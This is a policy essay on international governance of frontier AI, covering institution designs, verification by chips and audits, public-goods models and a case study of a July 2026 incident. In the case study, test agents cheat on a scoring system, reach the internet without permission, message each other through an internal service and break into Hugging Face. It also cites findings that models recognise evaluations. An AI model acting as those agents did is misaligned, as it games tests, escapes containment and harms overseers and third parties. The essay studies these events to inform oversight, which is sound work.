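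| Design | Powers | Entry conditions | Enforcement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Assess evidence and publish reports | None for UN members | None | Governments can ignore it |
| Nuclear-style inspectorate | Inspect sites and check accounts | An agreement to admit inspectors | Reports to the Security Council | The states with most to inspect can veto a response |
| Aviation-style audit | Examine national regulators and publish failings | Laws and a regulator that meet the standard | Other members restrict trade | It is hard to shut out the largest markets |
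| Framework convention | Hold meetings and negotiate protocols | Acceptance of broad principles | Whatever each protocol provides | Binding limits may take years |
| Treaty halting superintelligence | Cap training, track chips and restrict research | Acceptance of the caps and monitoring | Sanctions and, in the end, force | The leading states would have to stop |

A panel is the easiest to create, and the UN already has one. Since 1990 a similar panel on climate change has given governments a shared account of the science. This has helped them negotiate, but global emissions have kept rising.

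The IAEA mainly accounts for nuclear material. A state declares what it has, and inspectors measure it, seal containers, install cameras and look for discrepancies. They aim to notice in time if enough material for a bomb goes missing, which for plutonium means about eight kilograms. After the Gulf War of 1991 exposed Iraq's secret programme, the agency gained wider rights to look for undeclared work in states that accepted the Additional Protocol. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year and tested a bomb in 2006.

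The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige the five recognised nuclear powers to accept inspections, although they have voluntarily opened some civilian sites. All five also have a veto in the Security Council, to which the IAEA reports serious breaches. An AI inspectorate would have to begin with the United States and China, two of the states that the nuclear system constrains least.

Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues proposed the aviation model in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Their organisation would certify countries instead of companies. Auditors would check whether a country's laws and regulator met an international standard, and the regulator would oversee the country's developers. Members would ban imports of products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and might also stop exporting AI chips to them.

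Aviation shows how this pressure works. The International Civil Aviation Organization has no power to ground aircraft, but in 2015 it published a serious safety concern about Thailand's regulator, and Japan and South Korea then stopped Thai airlines from adding routes. Thailand reformed its regulator and re-examined its airlines, and the organisation withdrew the warning in 2017.

The United States might accept an audit of this kind more readily than foreign inspectors inside OpenAI. But it would first need a regulator with legal power over developers, and The Express Tribune reports that American executives have agreed only to a voluntary code. Macron suggested in his message to Bridgetown that companies should have to accept the Paris principles to gain market access, which would apply a similar threat to them directly.

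A framework convention like the one Singapore suggested can lead to binding limits quickly, as it did for the ozone layer, where limits took effect less than four years after states adopted the framework. States signed a framework convention on climate in 1992, but the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding targets, did not enter into force until 2005, and the United States never ratified it. Substitutes for ozone-damaging chemicals were fairly cheap, while replacing fossil fuels was expensive. Giving up a lead in AI would probably be more like giving up fossil fuels.

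The strictest design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, about a twentieth of what outsiders estimate was used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. It would also register clusters with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and restrict research that could make small training runs more dangerous.

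Even a cluster of 16 H100s could reach the cap in about five years. This simplified estimate assumes that each H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so the cluster would need about 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds. Better training methods could make the same number of operations more dangerous, so the coalition would have to lower the cap over time.

If a state defied the ban, members could respond with sanctions, sabotage and finally military force. Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the political will for this agreement. Of the five designs, only this one would directly stop the most advanced models from becoming more capable. It would also delay any medical or economic benefits those models might bring, and threatening to bomb data centres in a nuclear-armed state could itself cause a catastrophe.

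### How outsiders could check

Independent testing is the most mature verification method. British and American government institutes have examined some frontier models before release since 2024, and private evaluators do similar work. If two teams run the same test under the same conditions, they can compare results without trusting the developer's summary.

A test only shows what a model did on that occasion. Joe Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), gave models transcripts of test conversations and ordinary ones. Given one of each, the best model could identify the test about 83 per cent of the time. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that a model would behave the same way outside a test, although this finding does not prove that it would behave better during one.

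Audits go further by examining a company's records, security and staff as well as its models. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The lowest resembles the limited outside tests that companies already allow. The highest, which they treat as a long-term goal, should satisfy governments that expect each other to cheat. According to Biometric Update, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has proposed giving evaluators access similar to that of employees. This would help auditors at Anthropic but not at a company that refused such access.

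Inspectors can also look for the physical signs of a large training run. A run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. With cooling, they would use roughly 40 megawatts, as much as a small town. Satellite images can show buildings and cooling equipment on that scale, and electricity records can confirm that they are in use. Inspectors can identify a data centre from these signs, but they can't tell whether its chips are training a model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather. A run at the 10²⁴ cap would need only about 290 chips, too few to detect this way.

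For smaller sites, governments would have to count chips. Very few factories can make the most advanced ones, so governments could use a register to track each chip from the factory to its owner. No complete register exists, and one begun now would have to account for all the chips already sold. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024.

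A server could also check a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal must go both ways, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Companies have developed software for this, but no international body runs such a system.

Checking what the chips compute is much harder. Yonadav Shavit suggested one method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

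1. During training, chips save occasional snapshots of the model.
2. The developer gives inspectors a record of the data and instructions it used between snapshots.
3. Inspectors choose some of these intervals at random and repeat the training for them.
4. If the result does not match the next snapshot, the record is wrong.

Inspectors could check a random sample of intervals instead of repeating the whole run. If 1 per cent of the intervals were false, checking 300 would give about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false interval (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Nobody has shown that this works for a frontier model when the governments involved distrust each other. The inspectors would also handle valuable secrets, so they might have to work in a sealed facility that both sides controlled.

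Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues reviewed these ideas in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They describe six layers of verification. One uses security features inside chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three depend on people, including whistleblowers. The layers are largely independent, so a failure in one need not ruin the others. But Baker and colleagues warn that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the devices, and that governments could misuse them to spy or concentrate power.

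Whistleblowers need no new technology, and they can reveal a project that no inspector knew to look for. Since January 2026, California has protected employees of frontier developers who report serious dangers. Reporting a secret military project would be much riskier, particularly in China. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician, revealed details of Israel's nuclear programme to a British newspaper and spent 18 years in prison. A treaty could oblige members to offer asylum to such people, but this would help only those who managed to leave their country.

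A standards body could therefore start with testing, audits, reports from employees and a list of large data centres. These would be enough for an agreement among governments that mostly expect each other to comply. A treaty between hostile states that capped training would have to rely on chip monitoring, which is not ready.

### One threshold, from test to meeting

Suppose the institution proposed in the Finnish–Norwegian appeal had a capability threshold for cyber-attacks. A model would cross it if it broke into at least half of 20 well-defended test networks without human help and with its safeguards off.

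Suppose a model breaks into 11 of 20 networks when its developer runs the test during training, and 9 when independent evaluators repeat it. With so few networks, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the combined result is exactly half. The company would call this borderline, while a worried neighbour would call it a breach. Members could avoid the dispute by setting an earlier warning level, perhaps at 5 networks, and writing down in advance how to combine results.

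The table shows how long the process might take. The two weeks for notification come from EU law, which sets that limit for reporting that a model is large enough for extra duties. The 30 days for a meeting come from the Chemical Weapons Convention's deadline for special sessions of its members. The other times are assumptions.

| Step | Ordinary procedure | Emergency procedure |
|---|---|---|
| The developer confirms its result | 7 days | 1 day |
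| It notifies its government and the standards body | 14 days | 1 day |
| Independent evaluators repeat the test | 28 days | 7 days |
| Experts review both results and hear the developer | 14 days | 2 days |
| States meet | 30 days | 2 days |
| Total | 93 days | 13 days |

Three months would be too long if the company could use or release the model in the meantime. The agreement would need an automatic hold from notification, and the meeting would decide whether to lift it. Under a consensus rule, the developer's own government could block the meeting from lifting the hold but could not lift it alone. Without a hold, that government could veto any action and the company could carry on.

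A national government can act faster. In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models over a reported way to bypass their safeguards. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update. The standards body could rely on the same national powers to enforce a hold, provided the developer's country had them and was willing to use them.

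Fast holds also make mistakes more serious. If the body tested 60 harmless models a year and each had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, companies would face about three unnecessary holds a year. A second test with the same error rate would reduce that to about one every seven years, if the two tests failed independently. This is a good reason to take a week for the independent test, even in an emergency.

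### Everyone, or only the states that build?

A small group of the countries that develop frontier models could negotiate faster than the UN's 193 member states. It could share sensitive test results among fewer people, and its members would be the governments able to stop a company.

Clubs can also set rules for the rest of the world. The leading industrial countries created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has about 40 members but publishes lists of countries, including non-members, whose controls are too weak. Julia Morse found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that listed countries adopted laws against terrorist financing faster than others, partly because being listed made banks treat them as riskier.

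One argument for universal membership is that frontier AI could harm people in any country, because a published model can be run anywhere and a virus or a cyber-attack can cross any border. Poor countries are also the least able to respond. Gill said high-income countries have about 500 teams for handling computer-security incidents, while low-income countries have six. Poor countries therefore need warnings quickly, and a club of countries might keep those warnings secret. A universal body would also leave fewer countries to which a developer could move to escape the rules.

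Formal membership does not guarantee a country real influence. According to EconoTimes, Zambia abstained on Russia's resolution because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part properly in the next Global Dialogue.

The IAEA combines the two approaches. Nearly every state can join and vote in its general conference, but a board of 35 makes most decisions on inspections. The outgoing board appoints 13 members, mainly the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the conference elects the other 22. An AI body could reserve seats for the countries with the most computing power and let the other countries elect the majority. The reserved seats would make the body more attractive to the United States and China, although both might still reject a board that could outvote them.

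### Who would gain power

An AI institution could protect the countries and companies already ahead, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did for the five states that already had nuclear weapons. A cap on training would leave today's leaders with the best models, and chip monitoring would give them more information about everyone else. Costly tests might also keep small companies out of the market, a risk Biometric Update raises about broad pre-release requirements. Limiting the requirements to models near a dangerous threshold would spare most small companies, but not those trying to catch up with OpenAI.

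Having no institution also favours the powerful. Guterres said in Bridgetown that power was moving from states to a small number of companies and people. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted a frontier developer to pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and her government to be able to cut off a model in an emergency. Barbados has little chance of getting either promise by negotiating alone with an American company, but a larger group of buyers might do better.

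A fairer bargain would give countries something in return for accepting limits. Participants in Bridgetown suggested regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Guterres has proposed a fund to help countries build AI skills, with initial pledges of about $3 billion, but according to Berliner Zeitung, the summit's final declaration named no donors.

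The nuclear bargain also offered peaceful technology, and some of it helped spread the bomb. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Helping countries test models, or paying for their access to models that have passed testing, carries less of that risk than giving them a frontier model's files.

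## What the cases show about preventing a catastrophe

No worldwide body has yet imposed safety rules on frontier models, so any judgement about what one could achieve must rest on older treaties and the first AI agreements. The table shows how far each of the nine cases got through the five steps from setting a rule to preventing harm.

| Case | Agree | Join | Comply | Detect | Respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
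| Universal Declaration | Yes, without legal duties | 48 of the UN's 58 members voted for it | Varies widely | No checks of its own | None of its own |
| Convention against Torture | Yes, on a total ban | 176 parties, including the United States and China | Disputed | Governments' reports, and prison visits in some states | Advice that governments can ignore |
| Geneva Conventions | Yes | Every state | Often, but least towards civilians | The enemy and the Red Cross | Retaliation, and trials that often come late |
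| Chemical and biological weapons bans | Yes | Nearly every state | Members destroyed declared chemical stocks; Syria and the Soviet Union cheated | Inspectors for chemical weapons only | Syria lost its vote for five years |
| Autonomous weapons talks | On principles only | 128 members, by consensus | No new duties | None | None |
| UNESCO and Council of Europe texts | Yes, in general terms | 193 states for the voluntary text; only the EU has ratified the treaty | Little known change | Governments' own reports | Advice |
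| Red lines | Among scientists and campaigners | No government has adopted a list | Nothing binding yet | Proposed | Proposed |
| US–China understandings | On human control of nuclear weapons, and on further talks | Both | Unknown | None | A channel for messages |
| Proposed UN institution | Not yet | 32 states back the idea, without the United States or China | Nothing yet | Proposed | Proposed |

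Governments have often managed to agree on treaties and join them. They have been much worse at noticing breaches and acting on them, even under treaties that are decades old. In most of the AI cases, the question of breaches has not yet come up, because the governments that matter most have accepted few specific duties.

### What the successes share

The clearest successes are the destruction of the declared chemical weapons, the ban on blinding lasers, and the survival of most Western prisoners in German camps in the Second World War. None required a government to give up much that it still wanted. Germany also feared for its own soldiers held by the Allies.

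Governments could also enforce these rules on their own side, because their armies controlled the weapons and the camps. The rules still served their purpose when they were occasionally broken.

Success of this kind may be weak evidence that treaties can solve harder problems. Arce and Sandler's *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) reports a finding by Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, that states are most likely to agree on treaties that achieve little. Limits on frontier models would demand a great deal from the United States and China.

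### How AI differs

Inspecting AI would be easier in one way, because only a handful of companies build frontier models. Inspectors would have far fewer places to watch than the roughly 5,000 chemical plants open to inspection.

But those companies are mostly private, and a president who can order an army to lock up its gas shells usually needs a law to make a company secure a model. Biometric Update describes the American federal process for advanced models as voluntary, although California has binding rules.

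AI also changes faster than countries usually update treaties. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention first changed its lists of chemicals 22 years after it took effect. A list of tests for AI models might need changes every few months.

It is harder to verify the destruction of a dangerous AI model than of a chemical weapon, because a model can be copied. Inspectors can watch a tonne of mustard gas burn in a furnace and know that it is gone, but a government can delete a model in front of them and keep a copy on another disk.

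Finally, the harm may be irreversible. Members of the chemical weapons treaty could strengthen it after the attacks in Syria, but nobody could repair an AI treaty after a lasting loss of control over AI.

### Goods that depend on the weakest contributor

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the safe development of advanced AI may be a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped provide it. A company pays for its own safety measures but shares the benefit with the whole world, so it has a reason to spend too little and rely on others.

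How serious this free riding becomes depends on how individual efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three rules. If three countries contribute 5, 5 and 2 units of effort, the rules give these results:

- Summation: the world gets the total, 12. Cuts in greenhouse gases work roughly like this.
- Weakest link: the world gets the smallest contribution, 2. Polio can spread again from the one country that fails to eliminate it.
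- Best shot: the world gets the largest contribution, 5. One country that can deflect an asteroid protects all the others.

Hirshleifer, an American economist, showed that free riding is mildest under the weakest-link rule. A country that cuts its contribution from 2 to 1 leaves everyone with 1, and its neighbours cannot make up the difference. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this with people who contributed in turn, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. Free riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under best shot, as the theory predicts.

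This is encouraging only if every country wants the public good and can afford its share. Reviewing Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* in *Book Review*, Anomaly (2009) points out that failed states can be the weak links, which gives richer countries a reason to help them. The same reasoning would favour paying for testing laboratories in countries that cannot afford them, but it would not persuade a developer that expects to profit from taking the risk.

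AI safety combines several kinds of public good. Research is partly a best-shot good, because a reliable way to control AI systems could protect everyone even if only one laboratory discovered it. Under Hirshleifer's theory, best-shot goods are the most undersupplied. A laboratory may also hesitate to publish because, as Blomquist and colleagues note, safety research and dangerous abilities overlap. Avoiding accidents, by contrast, depends on what every developer does.

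### Ten developers

In an invented example, ten developers each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and following the standards cuts that to 0.1 per cent. If the risks are independent and nobody follows the standards, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent. If eight developers follow the standards and two don't, it is 1 − (0.999⁸ × 0.99²), or about 2.8 per cent.

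| Situation | Independent risks, one year | Independent risks, ten years | One shared cause, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody follows the standards | 9.6% | 63.4% | 1.0% |
| All ten follow them | 1.0% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| Eight follow them, two do not | 2.8% | 24.5% | 1.0% |
| Eight follow them, two race at 5% each | 10.5% | 66.9% | 5.0% |

If the risks are independent, partial membership is well worth having as long as the outsiders carry on as before. If they race instead, the total risk can end up higher than with no rules, as it does in this example once each outsider's risk passes about 4.5 per cent. If both outsiders are at 5 per cent, making the eight members perfectly safe would reduce the total only from 10.5 to about 9.8 per cent, so slowing the outsiders would achieve far more than a stricter standard for the members.

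Even full membership leaves nearly a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over a decade, if the yearly risk stays the same.

The last column no longer assumes that developers' failures are independent. All ten developers might use the same training method, which either fails for all of them or for none. The total risk is then the risk of the least careful developer, so with two developers outside the rules, it is the same as with no rules. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, compares the same two extremes and thinks the truth probably lies between them.

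AI safety is therefore closer to what Arce and Sandler call a "weaker-link" good than to a strict weakest-link good. The least careful developer matters most, but improvements by the others still help.

### Whether outsiders would race

The pessimistic row of the table depends on outsiders taking greater risks because others have slowed down. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence that competition can push developers this way. In the experiment, unsafe development earned more points in every round but built up a risk of losing everything. Two players who always chose safety could each expect 59 points, while two who never did would each get 68 if they escaped disaster, so never choosing safety was worse once the risk of disaster passed about 13 per cent. Falling behind still pushed players towards the unsafe choice. A laboratory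 game is weak evidence of how governments would behave, but the finding is a reason to worry about a treaty that leaves out the countries trying to catch up.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, give a more hopeful account. In their mathematical model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. If the more capable firm gets too far ahead of that research, both risk a disaster that ends their profits. The firms race when the danger is low, and either racing or restraint can persist when it is moderate. When the danger is high enough, racing is no longer a stable outcome, and self-interest alone can make the leader slow down. A firm that is behind still hurries to catch up, but this adds no danger until it takes the lead, because the risk depends only on the most capable AI.

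Restraint is harder to sustain in this model if firms can hide their newest abilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. That is a reason to require developers to report on AI systems they use only internally.

Conitzer's analysis helps show when a promise would be enough. Two developers each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. A developer gains 1 by starting, and each start harms both developers equally.

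If each start does 0.75 of damage and the damage adds up, a developer gains 0.25 by starting, whatever the other does. Both therefore start and each loses 0.5, although both would have been better off abstaining, so an agreement to abstain needs enforcement. If the first start does 1.5 of damage and a second adds none, each developer would start only if it expected the other to, because it would then lose 0.5 instead of 1.5. Each then mainly needs confidence that the other will abstain.

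Conitzer compares the second situation to two neighbours who share a house that may be highly flammable. Each lights candles only because the other does.

Real developers disagree about how large the danger is. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. A developer that thinks the damage is small will see no reason to slow down, whatever its rivals promise.

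Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did this by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. Barrett warns that strong trade restrictions may not be credible, because they also hurt the countries that impose them. For climate change, he recommends separate but linked agreements on individual gases. An AI treaty could similarly put incident reporting and limits on training in separate agreements, so a government that refused the limits could still share warnings.

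### The break-in of July 2026 as a test

The break-in at Hugging Face began during OpenAI's safety testing. OpenAI explains in its August 2026 technical report that it was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them in closed environments, with some safeguards off so that they would show their full ability.

The first signs came two months before the intrusion. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a message for other agents on an internal software service, which gradually became an unofficial message board. By 26 May agents had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed both problems around that time. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the service offline, closed some of the gaps, and resumed the tests on 7 July.

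Agents were back on the internet the next day, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI had not yet realised that its agents were responsible. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, linked it to the intrusion on 20 July and announced this the next day. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

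Many of the proposed standards would not have helped. OpenAI was already testing before release, and the testing itself caused the harm. The main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule applying only at release would not have covered it. A ban on hostile purposes would not have applied either, because nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They were trying to cheat on a test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) says that the agents spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating.

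A standard for containing models during tests would have been more useful. It could have required developers to keep test agents off the internet, monitor them and stop the test if one got out. OpenAI's technical report says that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. A standards body could require monitoring even in tests that switch off other safeguards, because a monitor that only watches an agent need not stop it from showing its full ability.

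Only OpenAI could have detected the breach early. Satellites and chip registers would have shown nothing unusual, and an inspector on an annual visit would probably have missed it. The team that noticed the problems in May could have told an outside authority, if it had recognised their importance and had a duty to report them. According to OpenAI, the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know how significant the message board was.

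A timely response would have depended on an automatic pause. If the illustrative 13-day emergency procedure for a UN institution had also covered escapes, OpenAI would have had to stop the tests on 29 June, two days after the alarm of 27 June. The governments would have met on 10 July, one day before the intrusion into Hugging Face began. Under the ordinary 93-day procedure, starting on 26 May, they would have met on 27 August, the day after OpenAI published its report.

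The pause would have worked only if the rule had left little to the judgement of the staff on duty, who in June thought the test could continue. Outside reviewers might also have approved the restart on 7 July, since they would have seen the same repairs that OpenAI saw.

Reporting every instance of cheating by an AI agent would make the serious ones harder to notice. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses the international scale for nuclear events, which runs from minor anomalies to major accidents such as Chernobyl, as a model for classifying AI risks. On an AI version, cheating inside a closed test might require only an internal note, while unauthorised internet access might require an immediate pause, and entry into another company's systems might require a warning to other governments.

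### Is the science ready for standards?

One objection to a standards body is that nobody knows what its most important standards should contain. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the science of building trustworthy AI does not yet fully cover the risks.

Conitzer ran into this difficulty in October 2026, when his working group at an event organised by the safety non-profit FAR.AI tried to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. One person declined to take part because he could not imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions that ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to understanding deeply how to make advanced AI good for humanity. Conitzer concluded that the participants were imagining different futures. Some were thinking of a better version of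 today's AI, some of machines that run factories, and some of systems whose reasoning people could not follow at all.

Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* replies that safety engineering has always developed in steps. Simple aircraft inspections grew into today's strict rules over decades, as engineers learned from failures. That method works in aviation because other engineers survive to study each crash. For AI, engineers would have to learn as much as possible from near misses such as the July break-in.

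A standards body could set some useful standards before the deeper problems are solved, such as how developers should isolate test agents, guard a model's files and report an escape. It could not yet write a test that proves a model is safe to build its own successor, and claiming otherwise would be dangerous.

### Can a treaty keep up?

Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has said that AI advances much faster than traditional policy cycles, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. The autonomous weapons talks are a discouraging precedent. Members are still working towards an accord after twelve years, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

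The Canadian think tank CIGI proposes a *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* to save time, but governments could still accept its principles and never ratify the protocols.

The Montreal Protocol has a better way to update technical details. If its members cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind every member without further ratification. An AI treaty could let members update tests and thresholds in the same way. This would make later changes faster, but governments would still have to agree on the treaty first, and some would refuse to give a majority that power.

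Even if treaty negotiations are slow, governments could require incident reports under their own laws now and adopt a common format in the meantime.

### When a certificate misleads

A weak standards body could do harm if people trusted it too much. If its certificate halved the danger of each use of an AI system but led power companies and hospitals to use such systems three times as often, the total danger would rise by half.

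The American regulator certified Boeing's 737 MAX after leaving much of the checking to Boeing, and other countries largely relied on that approval. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. After the second, China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did. Reliance on a shared approval had spread the American regulator's mistake to other countries, but regulators that could still act on their own limited the damage.

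The investigation of the July break-in had a similar weakness. OpenAI invited outside researchers but limited their work to 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That left out most of the warning signs in May and June. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the three investigators had a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. The investigators disclosed these limits, but a reader who saw only the word "independent" could easily assume they had examined everything.

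METR, the evaluation group that led the work, has since called for deeper investigations. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A standards body could demand this access and decide for itself which period to investigate. If it lacked those powers, it could at least state on every certificate what its staff had not checked.

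### National law and liability

Critics can also argue that national regulators and courts would achieve more than a new international body. The July break-in supports this argument. OpenAI and Hugging Face both have headquarters in the United States, so an American regulator with the right powers could have required a report and stopped the tests without a treaty. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

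Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm even where no regulator has written a rule. It works less well as the possible damage grows, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. For example, if a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can expect to pay at most $10 billion. If a catastrophe killed most people, there might also be no courts left to enforce liability.

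National law also applies only within a country's borders. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, lists weapons, cyber-attacks and competition between developers among the risks that extend beyond any single country. A government may also hesitate to regulate its own companies if their foreign rivals are unregulated, and a common standard would partly solve that problem.

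An international standard would need national regulators to enforce it, so strengthening them first would not be wasted effort. But a US regulator that could have stopped OpenAI's tests in June would have no power to stop the same tests in Beijing.
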